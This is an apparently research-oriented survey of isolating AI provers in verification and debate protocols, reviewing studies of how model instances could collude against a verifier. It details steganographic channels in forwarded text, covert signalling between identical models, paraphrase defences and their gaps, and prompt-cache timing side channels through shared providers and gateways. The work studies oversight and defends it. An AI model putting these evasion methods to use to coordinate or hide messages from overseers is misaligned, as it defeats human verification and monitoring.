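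The first experiment used a toy problem, deciding whether two graphs are the same apart from the names of their vertices. The dataset had 10,000 pairs of graphs with seven to eleven vertices each. Hammond and Adam-Day gave the verifier a smaller network than the provers, so that it could not solve every pair alone, and trained each protocol ten times by reinforcement learning. The verifier learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly with a single prover, but did not improve with two isolated provers or in a debate. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute this to the problem itself. With one prover, the verifier can use a simple method, picking a random vertex in one graph and checking whether the prover can find a similar one in the other. They think this method is harder to learn when a second prover is present.

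The second experiment was closer to real use. The verifier had to decide whether a Python program met its written specification. The data came from 4,877 programming problems, each with a correct solution and a version in which GPT-4o-mini had inserted a subtle bug. The median change was seven characters, and every altered program failed at least one test. GPT-4o played the provers and GPT-4o-mini played the verifier, in messages of at most 150 words. Over eight rounds, Hammond and Adam-Day fine-tuned the models on conversations that had earned them a reward.

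All the protocols beat a verifier trained alone. The single-prover protocol and mnip gained the most accuracy, around 11%. The experimenters also ran each test case ten times and counted the cases the verifier got wrong every time, and mnip did best on this measure. A modified training method improved every protocol on the same measure, and debate did particularly well with it, so the ranking depends partly on the training method.

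This experiment isolated the provers by showing each one only its own exchange with the verifier. For models that only take in and return text, this closes every direct channel between them except any through the machines that run them. But there was no comparison in which the provers could talk to each other, so the gains cannot be credited to isolation. In the printed mnip conversations, the verifier seems to have made little use of the isolation. It asked the two provers about different parts of the program and never put one prover's question to the other, which is what makes separate provers valuable in the theory. Hammond and Adam-Day warn that trained networks do not inherit the guarantees of the theorems, and that nobody should read their methods as guaranteeing safety.

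In one of their debate conversations, the verifier asks prover 1 to respond "given the explanation about sorting from Expert_2", and so accidentally passes along something prover 2 has just said. This does no harm in a debate, but in mnip it would break the isolation. The channel rule would not prevent it, since the verifier belongs to both channels.

### Schemes that do without isolation

Ordinary debate can let all participants see everything because it relies on rivalry between the two models. Chen, Kalai and Xi write in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that it assumes one model is truthful and both are equally able, and they doubt that either assumption is realistic. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras had already weakened the equal-ability assumption in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), though their protocols still need an honest side. They designed debates in which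 the honest side can win with a polynomial amount of computation even if the dishonest side has no limit.

*How to Avoid Debate*, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, removes the second model. A single prover, which is not assumed to be honest, tries to convince the verifier and has no other model to communicate with. Efficient proofs of this kind are impossible for arbitrary computations that consult an oracle, so the paper covers two restricted cases. In the first, the computation is *robust*, meaning that its output stays the same even if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. In the second, the oracle's answers follow a polynomial of low degree.

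Robustness helps because a dishonest prover must misreport many judgments to change a robust conclusion. Suppose a conclusion rests on 100,000 human judgments and would survive errors in up to 1% of them. To support the opposite conclusion, a prover must misreport more than 1,000 judgments. If the verifier can hold the prover to its full list and then checks 300 entries at random, it has about a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. Random checks don't give this protection to a conclusion that depends on a single judgment.

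*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reviews experiments on a much looser arrangement than these protocols, in which one model argues for an answer and a judge asks it questions. When the model had to defend the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than when they watched two models debate. Dropping the second prover removes the risk of collusion, but unless a formal proof replaces that prover, the verifier also loses a source of objections.

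*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) also uses one prover, but isolates its answers from one another. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The model has no memory of the first question when it answers the second, so it can act as any number of separate provers.

Their protocol is for robust computations and uses this to save work:

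1. The prover computes a long encoded record of the computation, including every answer it claims to have had from the oracle, but does not send it.
2. The verifier saves the prover's state at that moment.
3. Whenever the verifier wants to read one entry of the record, it restores the saved state and asks for that entry alone.
4. The verifier checks that the entries fit together, and compares a sample of the claimed oracle answers with the real oracle.

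The prover cannot adjust one entry to suit another, because it never learns which others the verifier has read. Guan and colleagues ran the protocol on computations with up to 2^26 oracle calls (about 67 million), using a small image classifier as the oracle. The verifier made a median of about 76 calls, at a soundness error of 2^-40. After a one-off preparation, it was faster than doing the whole computation when there were more than about seven million oracle calls, and took an eighth of the time at the largest size. In a second test, on a standard hashing task, they added rewinding to an existing proof system, and the prover ran about twice as fast.

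These tests measured resource use, not soundness. Guan and colleagues state that the soundness guarantee fails if the prover can use external storage that the verifier does not rewind, and even a single file would be enough. In a record with 2^26 entries, writing down an entry's position takes 26 bits, so a prover that left a note of the first two positions would pass 52 bits to later runs. Under the 2^ℓ bound, 40 bits are enough to remove the guarantee when the error is 2^-40.

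| Scheme | What each prover sees | What must stay separate | What else the verifier assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-prover proof | Its own questions | The provers | Nothing about their honesty |
| Debate with cross-examination | Debaters see everything; a copy sees the transcript up to its saved point and one question | Each copy from the later discussion and from other copies | An honest debater able to find the flaw |
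| Ordinary debate | Everything | Nothing | One truthful debater, with enough ability to win |
| Single-prover proof | The whole conversation | Nothing | A robust computation or a structured oracle |
| Rewound prover | The conversation up to the saved point and what follows in that run | Each run from the others | A robust computation |

### When the verifier carries the message

The provers in a multi-prover proof cannot communicate directly, but both communicate with the verifier. If what the verifier hears from one prover affects what it sends to the other, the verifier becomes a channel between them. Yang's 2013 thesis, *Zero-Knowledge Multi-Prover Interactive Proofs*, describes this as a "hidden fatal flaw" in published protocols, whose designers forbade direct communication between the provers but never showed that the provers could not communicate through the verifier. According to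 Yang, the 1988 zero-knowledge protocol of Ben-Or and colleagues requires some communication between the provers, to stop a dishonest verifier from posing as a faithful go-between. Yang and Crépeau, who supervised the thesis, repeated the criticism in a 2016 paper subtitled *Unsound Foundations*.

An ordinary interview can break isolation in the same way. Suppose a verifier asks instance 1 an opening question, uses the answer to choose one of eight follow-ups, and then asks both instances that follow-up as a cross-check. Instance 1 can steer the choice through its opening answer, and instance 2 can infer the choice from the question it receives. With eight possible follow-ups, this can pass log₂ 8 = 3 bits from instance 1 to instance 2.

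The count changes with the details:

- If the verifier may also decide to ask no follow-up, there are nine possible outcomes, which carry up to 3.17 bits.
- If the opening answer only narrows the eight questions to one of four pairs and the verifier tosses a coin within the pair, instance 1 controls the pair but not the coin, and 2 bits pass.
- If the verifier draws the follow-up at random, whatever the opening answer was, nothing passes.
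- If the verifier composes its follow-ups freely instead of choosing from a list, three bits is no longer a ceiling.

If the verifier chooses one of eight follow-ups in each of twenty interviews, those choices can leak up to 60 bits. One bit per round defeats the colouring protocol, and the verifier could leak that bit by choosing between two standard wordings of the same question according to how convincing the first prover sounded. Answers that the verifier forwards in full can carry more, including messages hidden in their wording.

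The verifier in the colouring protocol avoids all this because it draws both questions before it hears either answer. A more general test is to imagine replacing the verifier with two clerks in separate rooms who share only a list of random numbers. If each clerk could conduct one of the interviews alone, and the two only had to meet at the end to compare answers, then the verifier carries no information between the provers. A clerk may still ask instance 1 follow-up questions based on its earlier answers, as long as the questions to instance 2 do not depend on those answers.

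The eight-question interview fails the test, but it can be repaired in two ways. The verifier can choose the follow-up in advance, though it will sometimes ask a useless one. Or it can put all eight follow-ups to fresh copies of instance 2 every time and compare only the answer that matters. This takes more queries, but instance 1 can no longer influence what instance 2 receives.

### Coordination that looks like noise

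Yang explains that it is not enough to require that neither prover can learn anything about the other's question from what the verifier sends. Provers can use what physicists call *non-local* correlations to coordinate without exchanging messages, and a careless verifier can supply these correlations by accident.

The CHSH test shows how a protocol can break isolation itself. Two devices each receive a bit and must give different answers if both bits are 1 and equal answers otherwise. Suppose that during the test each device reports its bit to the verifier, which then draws a random bit r. The verifier returns r to the first device and also to the second, but flips the second device's copy if both reported bits are 1. Each device sees what looks like a fair coin toss, from which it can learn nothing about the other's bit. But if both devices answer with the bit the verifier returned, they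 succeed every time, beating the 75% limit.

No verifier would do exactly this on purpose, but a program may do something equivalent if it computes a response from both provers' answers and then scrambles it so that neither prover can read the other's answer. An analyst who measured only how much each prover had learned would report zero leakage.

Earlier work by Crépeau, Salvail, Simard and Tapp introduced a stricter condition, *statistical isolation*, which also rules out such correlations. Yang uses it to define *strongly isolating* verifiers, which provably prevent the provers from communicating or coordinating non-locally through them. He reports that such a verifier can run an existing multi-prover protocol powerful enough for all of NEXP, but not the existing zero-knowledge versions, so he built a new zero-knowledge protocol that it can run. The flaw therefore lies in the design of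 particular protocols, and fixing it does not reduce the power of multi-prover proofs.

The CHSH example already violates isolation if isolation is defined by what would change if one question changed. When r and b stay fixed and b is 1, changing a changes the bit that the second device receives. For the same reason, a verifier applying the 2^ℓ bound should count every bit that it computes from one prover's answers and sends to another, including bits that look random to the recipient.

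### What provers remember from earlier runs

Memory creates a similar problem across sessions. In quantum cryptography, Barrett, Colbeck and Kent pointed out in 2013 that an untrusted device can record its inputs and outputs during one run and reveal them through the results its owner announces in a later run, even though each run may look secure by itself. Throwing away every used device would solve the problem, but it is expensive.

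An AI instance is much easier to discard. The operator ends the session and starts a new one from the same weights, which clears the instance's context but not any files or tool histories it wrote to. The condition that Guan and colleagues attach to rewinding therefore applies equally to a verifier that questions the same provers week after week.

The memory does not help the provers when the questions are fresh and independent, as in the colouring protocol, but it can help them when the verifier reuses questions. Suppose the verifier has a bank of 100 question pairs, draws one at random for each run, and no question occurs in more than one pair. After 100 runs, provers that pool their notes will have seen about 63 of the pairs. When one of those pairs comes up again, each prover can tell from its own question which question the other has received. They can then give matching false answers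 without communicating during the run.

A verdict of "accepted" or "rejected" depends on both provers' answers, so if the verifier announces it after each run, the provers learn which of their prepared answers clashed. They can use this to correct their answers one by one if the questions come from a fixed bank, though it soon stops being useful when the questions are new each time.

### Collusion without a message

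Isolation is one of several ways a designer can make it harder for AI systems to collude against their overseers. In *Applying superintelligence without collusion* (2022), Eric Drexler argued that superintelligent systems would not inevitably collude and act as one, because collusion depends on conditions that designers can influence. Designers can use systems that differ in design and training, give them competing tasks, and restrict what they remember and whom they can communicate with.

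The usual objection is that similar systems may be able to coordinate without communicating. Two copies of one model, each asked to criticise the other's work, could both reason that they think alike, so if one stays silent, the other will too. The judge would then see a false claim go unchallenged, even though the copies exchanged no messages.

How damaging this is depends on which assumption a protocol relies on. It doesn't affect the colouring protocol, because the bound of 11/12 already allows for identical provers. Debate is much more vulnerable, because its guarantee requires one side to point out the other's lies. If both sides decide not to, even perfect isolation doesn't help, because the judge has no other participant able to find the flaw. Cross-examination has the same weakness, since the copies are useful only if someone asks them the question that would expose a lie.

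Drexler's advice to use different systems is reasonable for debate, because two unrelated models have less reason to expect that both will stay silent. But debate works best when the two sides are equally able, and the easiest way to ensure that is to use two copies of the same model. The advice also applies only partly to cross-examination, where the opponents can be different models but the copy being questioned must be the same model as the debater it speaks for. Otherwise, the debater could disown the copy's answers.

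## Experiments on hidden messages in text passed between models

A verifier that forwards one prover's answer to another also forwards any message hidden in the wording. Gustavus Simmons described the same difficulty in 1984 as the *prisoners' problem*. Two prisoners want to plan an escape, but a warden reads their letters and delivers only those that look innocent. The prisoners must therefore hide their plan in letters that look like small talk.

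Like the warden, the verifier can refuse to pass any messages between the provers, as it does in the colouring protocol. Even then, it may leak a few bits if one prover's answer shapes the other's next question. A protocol built on argument and rebuttal has to forward text, so it matters how much hidden information that text can carry and how much of it the verifier can remove.

### How much a choice of wording can carry

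If an answer can take any of M forms, all equally acceptable to the verifier, a sender choosing among them can convey log₂ M bits to a receiver who knows what each form stands for. An answer with ten places where either of two words would do has 2^10 = 1,024 versions, so it can carry ten bits. Under the 2^ℓ bound, ten bits can multiply the provers' chance of getting a false claim accepted by up to 1,024.

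Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, proves a lower bound on how much information colluding AI agents can pass when their messages must follow a set of rules. If the rules allow M different valid messages and nothing fixes the choice between them, the agents can pass at least log₂ M bits per message, provided the receiver can reliably tell which one it got.

If writers normally prefer the first word nine times out of ten, a warden who reads enough letters might still notice a sender who uses both words equally often. Keeping to the usual nine-to-one ratio is safer, but each place then carries only about 0.47 bits, or 4.7 bits across all ten places.

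By Christian Cachin's definition, a method of hiding messages in text is perfectly secure if the texts it produces occur with exactly the same probabilities as ordinary texts. Anyone who sees only the text can then do no better than guess whether it contains a message, however much computing power they have. If the probabilities differ slightly, observers get a slight advantage, which grows with the number of texts they see.

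Purpose-built algorithms come close to this ideal. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) describes one that hides messages in text generated by a language model. Detectors trained to recognise its output were right around 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Three people also struggled to tell 250 texts with hidden messages from 250 without.

Cachin's definition compares suspect texts with ordinary ones, so an observer needs to know what ordinary texts look like. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that nobody knows this for the written reasoning of language models. To collect examples of innocent reasoning, an observer would already need to know which examples hide nothing, and normal reasoning varies a great deal between models. Strange text may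 also be innocent. They reproduce a passage from OpenAI's o3 whose odd wording could be a code or just a side effect of training.

A verifier that has the provers' weights could sample thousands of answers and learn how the model usually writes. But if the model already varies its wording to signal something, the sample will contain those signals, and the verifier will mistake them for its normal writing.

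### Using a code that someone supplies

A model that can use a code it is given may still be unable to agree on one with another instance, and neither ability means that it will develop a code without being asked. The evidence is strongest for the use of supplied codes.

Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026), in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, with their private reasoning switched off. The models had to write on an ordinary topic and hide a list of ten values in the text. The prompt explained the task and gave two worked examples. In the harder version, each value was one of five symbols, so the list held up to 23 bits, and most of the tests asked for only one or two sentences of text. Several combinations of model and code conveyed the list accurately in text that a monitor, GPT-5-mini,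 rated as inconspicuous without seeing the code.

Schulz and colleagues also trained a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, by reinforcement learning to hide five binary values. It became nearly perfect within about a hundred training steps, even though messages the monitor rated as more suspicious earned less reward. It also learned quickly when it had to design the code itself. In that version, a fresh instance of the same model read the message using a description of the code.

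Hiding reasoning was much harder for models than hiding messages. It requires working through a problem step by step inside text that appears to be about something else. After 760 training steps, the same Qwen model got only 69% of the hidden intermediate results right, where guessing would give 50%. When Schulz and colleagues instead trained models on worked examples, hidden reasoning took 2.4 to 20 times as much training as hidden messages, and some models didn't learn it in the time allowed.

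This is reassuring for people who monitor a model's reasoning, but it does not help a verifier that questions provers separately. Prover 1 already knows its own question, so it only needs to pass on a fact or two in the forwarded text, which is easier than computing something there.

It has become easier to get language models to hide messages in text. In *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (2023), Roger and Greenblatt used 2,000 examples to teach GPT-3.5-Turbo a code for one of 18 dates, or about 4.2 bits, and the model failed to learn it properly in two of six training runs. The model also had to work out the date, which is harder than only passing on a message. In *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (2024), Motwani and colleagues presented what they believed was the first complete set of tests for steganography in language models. By 2025, according to Schulz and colleagues,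 Zolkowski and colleagues had found that frontier models could hide messages, though the best result for hidden reasoning was tracking a two-valued variable through a few updates.

### Two instances that agreed on nothing

In *For Your Eyes Only*, Shirnin and Kudelya (2026) tested whether two instances can communicate covertly without being given a code. They showed one instance two words, told it which was the target, and had it write a description of each. A second instance of the same model saw the words and the descriptions, but nothing else from the first instance, and had to name the target. Each game therefore conveyed one bit. Both instances knew the rules, but neither had been trained for the game.

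The experiment used 300 pairs of words. Each pair was played twice, with the target switched, and counted as a success only if the receiver was right both times, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. Senders free to write anything often marked the target openly. In a second condition, Shirnin and Kudelya told senders that an uninformed reader would check the descriptions for explicit signals. GPT-4o-mini played this reader, and every game it flagged counts as a failure in the last column of the table.

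| Model | Free to write anything | Told to hide the signal | Flagged games counted as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96% | 92% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95% | 65% | 64% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 54% | 39% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 97% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 80% | 39% | 37% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98% | 24% | 23% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69% | 9% | 5% |

The low scores are hard to interpret. Each sender could use up to 2,500 tokens (words or pieces of words), including its reasoning, and an unfinished answer counted as a failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro often reached the limit while still deciding how to conceal the signal. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored lowest, but Schulz and colleagues trained the same model to near-perfect messaging in about a hundred steps, so a model that fails without training may need only a little to succeed.

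The high scores also call for caution. GPT-4o-mini, a small model, checked only for explicit pointers. Shirnin and Kudelya acknowledge that some of the signals it let through could reasonably count as open ones, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92% does not measure undetectable communication in Cachin's sense. The receiver was also told there was a signal to find.

Still, the result matters to a verifier because, if text passes between two identical instances, their similarity can replace an agreed code. The sender can choose the signal it would look for itself, and a copy is likely to look for the same one, much as two friends separated in a strange city might both head for the main station. Being identical is not enough on its own for either instance to learn the other's questions.

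In that case, provers from different model families should coordinate less well than copies of the same model. Shirnin and Kudelya tested this on 30 word pairs for which Gemini 3.1 Pro, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen 3.6 Plus had each succeeded with a copy of itself, but now used different models as sender and receiver. Success fell from 100%, which the choice of word pairs guaranteed, to between 40% and 83%. Guessing would give 25%, so using two different models weakens this channel but doesn't close it.

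### Codes that arise in training

In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, Ibanez-Lissen and colleagues (2025) studied whether training could produce a code that nobody had asked for. They put training pressure on a model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. They report that this led the model to encode parts of its reasoning, and that the encoding generalised to other concepts.

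Schulz and colleagues interpret the result more narrowly. They say the models learned to avoid words that a monitor searched for, while their reasoning stayed legible and was not disguised as being about something else. But they accept that hidden messages between models can emerge when models are trained against a monitor, and cite a 2024 experiment by Mathew and colleagues.

The dispute is partly about the word "steganographic", but the experimental setting matters more for verification. In the experiment by Skaf and colleagues, a model wrote in code for its own later use within one chain of thought. Separated provers would need to develop a code that works across contexts, and they would need a reason to do so. Training under the protocol could give them that reason. Hammond and Adam-Day rewarded both provers for getting a claim accepted, but neither prover saw the other's text, so signalling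 could not increase their reward. If the verifier had forwarded the first prover's answers to the second, any wording habit that helped the second match the first would have earned both a reward.

### Rewriting an answer before forwarding it

Rewriting a text may destroy a hidden message even when a monitor cannot detect it. Dimgba and Williams (2026), in *STEGOGUARD-LM*, tested this on answers written by two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct. They used software to hide messages in two ways. One method controlled the choice of each token and hid about one bit per token, or roughly 60 to 270 bits per answer. The other replaced words with synonyms and hid only one to four bits per answer. A smaller model, Gemma-2-2B, then rewrote the answers, with instructions to keep the meaning and change the wording.

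They compared rewriting every answer with rewriting only those that a detector flagged. The table gives the results for 104 answers of each kind.

| Which answers the defender rewrote | Long messages broken | Synonym messages broken | Ordinary answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 104 | 103 | 104 |
| Those flagged by a sensitive detector | 104 | 72 | 35 |
| Those flagged by a detector set to give about 1% false alarms | 51 | 1 | 1 |

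Rewriting worked, but the cautious detector almost never triggered it for the synonym messages, because a message of one to four bits changes only a few words and leaves little to detect. This gap is the main worry for a verifier, since one bit per round is enough to defeat the colouring protocol. It would be minor in most settings, because such a short message can't carry a password.

In a test with 48 answers and the sensitive detector, Dimgba and Williams also let senders change methods when a message failed to get through. Senders that could switch between the two methods delivered 19 bits in the last round, while those that kept repeating their first attempt delivered 10. This difference could be due to chance, since it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Every successful message used synonyms.

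A verifier can avoid the detector's weakness by rewriting everything it forwards, though the rewriter may occasionally garble an honest argument. The 103 out of 104 figure doesn't measure leakage, because a message counted as broken unless the receiver recovered all of it, and the receiver followed a fixed decoding procedure that often returned nothing. Random guessing would recover a one-bit message half the time and a four-bit message one time in sixteen. Rewriting defeated that procedure, but a more capable receiver might have recovered something from the rewritten text.

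Roger and Greenblatt tried to measure how much hidden information survives paraphrasing. They built the strongest hiding schemes they could, most of them on GPT-4, and had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the results. Under the best conditions they found, no scheme conveyed more than three bits per kilobyte of text (perhaps 170 words) on average. They estimated capacity from how often the whole message survived. They note that this method understates the true capacity, although two other methods gave similar results.

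The rewriter was a weaker model, chosen so that it could not recognise the hidden message and preserve it. Shirnin and Kudelya's results give a verifier a further reason not to use a copy of the provers as the rewriter. A copy may notice the same signals that the second prover would, and keep them because they seem important.

### Why a choice of content survives

A good rewriter keeps the meaning of a text, so it also keeps any message hidden in the meaning. Suppose a program contains ten equally serious bugs and a verifier asks prover 1 to describe any three. There are 120 ways to choose three bugs out of ten, so the choice alone can carry log₂ 120, or about 6.9, bits. If the order counts as well, there are 720 possibilities, or about 9.5 bits. A rewriter can change every sentence and remove the information in the order by sorting the bugs by line number, but it cannot replace one bug with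 another without changing the answer.

Invented details cause a similar problem. Roger and Greenblatt point out that a rewriter may leave an unfamiliar acronym unchanged because it can't tell whether the acronym is real. They suggest penalising answers that look suspiciously hard to paraphrase.

Tailor compared several defences on tasks such as planning, negotiation and summarising, using open models with seven and eight billion parameters. Tailor measured how much more often a trained decoder could identify the hidden information than someone who always made the most likely guess. Paraphrasing reduced this advantage only from 0.315 for unaltered messages to 0.241, while a fixed message format reduced it to zero. In a separate breakdown by task, the advantage was about 0.35 for planning and negotiation, where many different answers are acceptable, and about 0.02 for summarising, where the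 source text determines most of the content. These are one researcher's results on small models, so the exact figures may not carry over to larger ones, but the pattern fits the log₂ M count.

Information may be easier for models to hide in content than in wording. In one task from Schulz and colleagues, the model looked for a good way to pack a set of items and could try combinations in any order. Hidden reasoning, which had failed almost everywhere else, worked when the model could encode its steps in the choice of combinations. GPT-5.5 recorded 24 steps without an error and got the hidden problem right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer directly. Schulz and colleagues suspect that arbitrary choices are convenient because they demand no other work from the model, and warn that agents make many such choices, such as naming variables in a program.

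The verifier's best defence is to stop the prover from choosing which bugs to report and in what order. It can ask for all ten bugs and sort them itself, or draw three at random from the full list. This works only if the verifier can tell that the list is complete, because a prover that can leave bugs out can still encode a message in which ones it reports.

### What an unreliable bit is worth to two provers

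Anwar and colleagues propose a way to detect a hidden message without examining the text. A tester gives the same message to the suspected receiver and to a trusted reader of similar ability that does not know the code, then measures how much it helps each of them with a task. If the message raises the receiver's accuracy by 30 percentage points and the trusted reader's by 5, the 25-point gap suggests that the receiver extracted information the trusted reader could not. Because the test measures behaviour, it can in principle detect even messages that are perfectly hidden by Cachin's standard.

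A suitable trusted reader is hard to find. If two provers share weights and use that similarity as their code, every copy of the model can read it. A model from another family is a better choice, but in Shirnin and Kudelya's experiment such models could often read the signals too, which would shrink the gap. The test also needs a task on which the hidden information makes a difference, and enough trials to measure that difference.

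None of these experiments tested two instances with the same weights in a verification protocol where they gained from a false claim. The colouring protocol on the four-vertex graph gives some idea of what the measured rates would mean in such a protocol. Suppose in each round the verifier showed prover 2 a comment from prover 1 before prover 2 answered, and prover 1 used the comment to send the one bit their plan requires. The provers would never fail if the bit always arrived correctly, but they would fail two times out of three when it arrived wrong.

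Gemini 3.1 Pro's 92% is the rate at which both games in a pair succeeded, so its success rate in single games must have been between 92% and 96%. Provers with that reliability would fail about 3% to 6% of rounds, compared with 8% for the best provers without a channel. Their chance of passing sixty rounds would rise from about 0.5% to between 3% and 18%. A verifier could compensate with more rounds, at least until the provers found a more reliable signal. A signal that is wrong more than one time in eight is worse than no channel, and the other six models all had higher error rates than that.

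Roger and Greenblatt's figure of three bits per kilobyte for rewritten text is too high for this protocol. Each round on the four-vertex graph offsets only about an eighth of a leaked bit, and at that rate a rewritten comment can leak this much in about 40 characters. With longer comments, the general bound gets weaker with every round, so asking more questions no longer helps. The figure is also a maximum only for the schemes they built in 2023, while the bound needs a limit that holds for every scheme the provers might use.

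## Measurements of leakage through shared machines and model services

A verifier that never shows one prover's text to the other might also put each prover's files and tools in a separate *container*, a walled-off group of programs that shares an operating system with its neighbours, or in a separate *virtual machine*, a simulated computer with its own operating system. Neither prover can then open the other's files, but both may still run on the same hardware and get their answers from the same model server. Researchers have measured how much information leaks in such arrangements.

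### Why a neighbour's activity shows

Two virtual machines on one physical computer usually share the processor's caches (small, fast memories for recently used data), the connection to main memory, and the disks. They may also take turns on the same processor core. In AI systems, users may also share accelerators (the chips that do most of a model's arithmetic) and the program that runs the model, which often processes many users' requests in one batch.

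Shared resources have limited capacity, so one user's heavy use slows the others down, either because they wait longer or because their data has been dropped from a full cache. *A Placement Vulnerability Study in Multi-tenant Public Clouds*, a 2015 paper on rented virtual machines, compares a machine's memory speed with its speed when nobody is competing for the memory. How reliable the slowdown is as a signal depends on the shared resource and largely on how heavily the other virtual machine loads it.

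### Audits of prompt caches

Before a language model writes its first word, it processes the whole prompt and computes a set of numbers for each token, which it uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers are called the *attention state*, or KV cache. Two prompts that open with the same text produce the same numbers for that opening, so a provider can store the numbers and reuse them. This is called *prompt caching*, and it makes repeated prompts cheaper and faster to answer.

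A fast response suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same opening. If several customers share the cache, one can learn about another's prompts from response times.

Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers for prompt caching by measuring response times. They compared prompts that began with the same text as an earlier request with entirely new prompts. The two sets of times should look alike if the later request can't use a cache entry from the earlier one. Changing which account sends the earlier request shows which accounts share a cache.

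Gu and colleagues compared the two sets of response times with the two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For every time t, the test compares the share of responses in each set that arrived within t, then takes the largest gap between the two shares. They reported caching only if a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 100 million tests. With 250 response times in each set, the gap has to be at least about 28 percentage points.

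Gu and colleagues found that seven providers, including OpenAI, shared caches between customers. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) reports that most providers have since limited each cache to a single account or organisation.

That change protects unrelated users from each other, but it doesn't stop leakage between two provers that a verifier runs on its own account, because both belong to the same organisation. Gu and colleagues did not count sharing within one organisation as a flaw, which is reasonable if the concern is privacy.

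The strict threshold is meant to prevent false accusations against providers, whereas a verifier needs an upper limit on what leaks. Suppose a cached opening produces a quick response 60% of the time and a new one 40% of the time. The test would usually miss this 20-point gap, but a gap of that size could carry about seven bits over 250 requests.

### Gateways that merge their customers

Many customers reach models through a *gateway*, a service that forwards requests to several providers and handles the billing. In November and December 2025, Fahey tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, both directly and through the gateway OpenRouter. All three providers kept each account's cache separate when reached directly. But OpenRouter forwards requests under its own credentials by default, so a provider sees all OpenRouter users as one customer.

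In tests through the gateway, Groq always reported cache hits between accounts. Fireworks answered in 0.386 seconds on average when another account had already sent the prompt's opening, compared with 0.428 seconds for new text, a highly significant difference. OpenAI reported hits for only 4.8% of requests between accounts, well below the 50% that Fahey had set as the criterion for detection. Even so, genuine hits could not be coincidences, because the prompts were random strings about 4,000 tokens long. The sharing disappeared when users supplied their own provider credentials.

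Fahey's results within a single account show that timing can be an unreliable test for caching. OpenAI's response times gave no significant sign of caching, although the usage report attached to each answer listed how many tokens had come from the cache. Groq's cached answers were slower on average than its uncached ones. Anyone who can read the usage report can detect caching without timing the responses, so an audit that finds no timing difference hasn't shown that the channel is closed.

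In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) set up five open-source gateways to find where the separation between customers is lost. None gave each customer separate provider credentials by default. When two customers shared a credential, all five let one customer detect text that the other had cached, at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

They also examined 28 popular models on OpenRouter, chosen from its rankings for one week in the summer of 2026. Twelve showed cache hits between accounts on at least one route, and one showed none on the route tested. Results for eleven were inconclusive, and four were not tested. Fahey had told OpenRouter about the problem in November 2025.

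On one live service, Sun and colleagues also recovered a secret from cache reports alone, using accounts they controlled. The secret was a sequence of eight words, each drawn from four possibilities, so it held 16 bits. The experiment took 258 requests, including the controls. Under the 2^ℓ bound, 16 leaked bits can multiply dishonest provers' chance of success by up to 65,536. The account holding the secret did nothing to help, whereas two dishonest provers would be cooperating.

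### What counts as a separate customer

In one experiment by Sun and colleagues, separation enforced by the provider stopped cached text from crossing between customers. The text crossed in all five trials in which the customers shared both an account and a namespace, a label sent with each request, and in none of the ten trials in which either one differed. However, the provider did not promise that the namespace would keep customers apart, so only separate accounts offered a documented boundary.

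Sun and colleagues report that OpenAI separates caches by organisation, so two access keys from one organisation share a cache. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)*, an older documentation page, also describes separation between organisations. The newer version, *Prompt caching*, describes separation between workspaces within an organisation on Anthropic's own service and some partner platforms. A verifier could give each prover its own workspace on those services. Sun and colleagues report that Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud still separate caches by organisation.

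A gateway can undo any of these divisions. When Sun and colleagues chained two gateways, the inner one could overwrite the customer identity that the outer one had preserved, and the customers then shared a cache again. The verifier therefore has to check which identity reaches the provider.

Running the provers one after the other doesn't clear the cache. Anthropic keeps entries for at least five minutes, or at least an hour if the customer pays for the longer option, and each use renews the period. It deletes expired entries promptly but not immediately, so a verifier that waits six minutes between interviews can't be sure the cache is empty.

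Full separation requires a large service to process the same long instructions again for every customer. In a simulation by Sun and colleagues, it increased the work of processing prompts to between 2.29 and 3.14 times the original. Sharing only the public opening of each prompt, and separating everything after it, added 1.7 to 2.5%. A verifier with two provers has less reason to avoid full separation, because at worst it has to process the instructions twice.

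The risk from these leaks depends on what the provers can do. In the colouring protocol, a prover only receives and returns text. It doesn't choose how its prompt begins, and the response time and usage report go to the verifier. A cache hit makes its answer arrive sooner but doesn't change the text it reads, so it can't learn anything from a shared cache unless the verifier passes on the timing. A prover that can call the model service itself, or run programs with access to a clock, may be able to measure timing directly. Removing those tools may isolate the provers better than any arrangement of accounts.

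### Attention state on shared servers

A verifier that runs an open model on its own server has to set up cache separation itself. *Governing the KV Cache*, a 2026 paper on the serving programs vLLM and SGLang, explains that all customers share the stored attention state by default. The label on each stored block depends only on the text, not on who sent it. Each label also incorporates the previous block's label, so a match runs from the start of the prompt to the first block that differs. The response time can therefore indicate how much of a prompt matches.

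Sun and colleagues cite two earlier attacks, Early Bird and PromptPeek, that reconstructed other users' cached prompts on controlled servers. They also note that vLLM has an optional setting that keeps cache entries separate.

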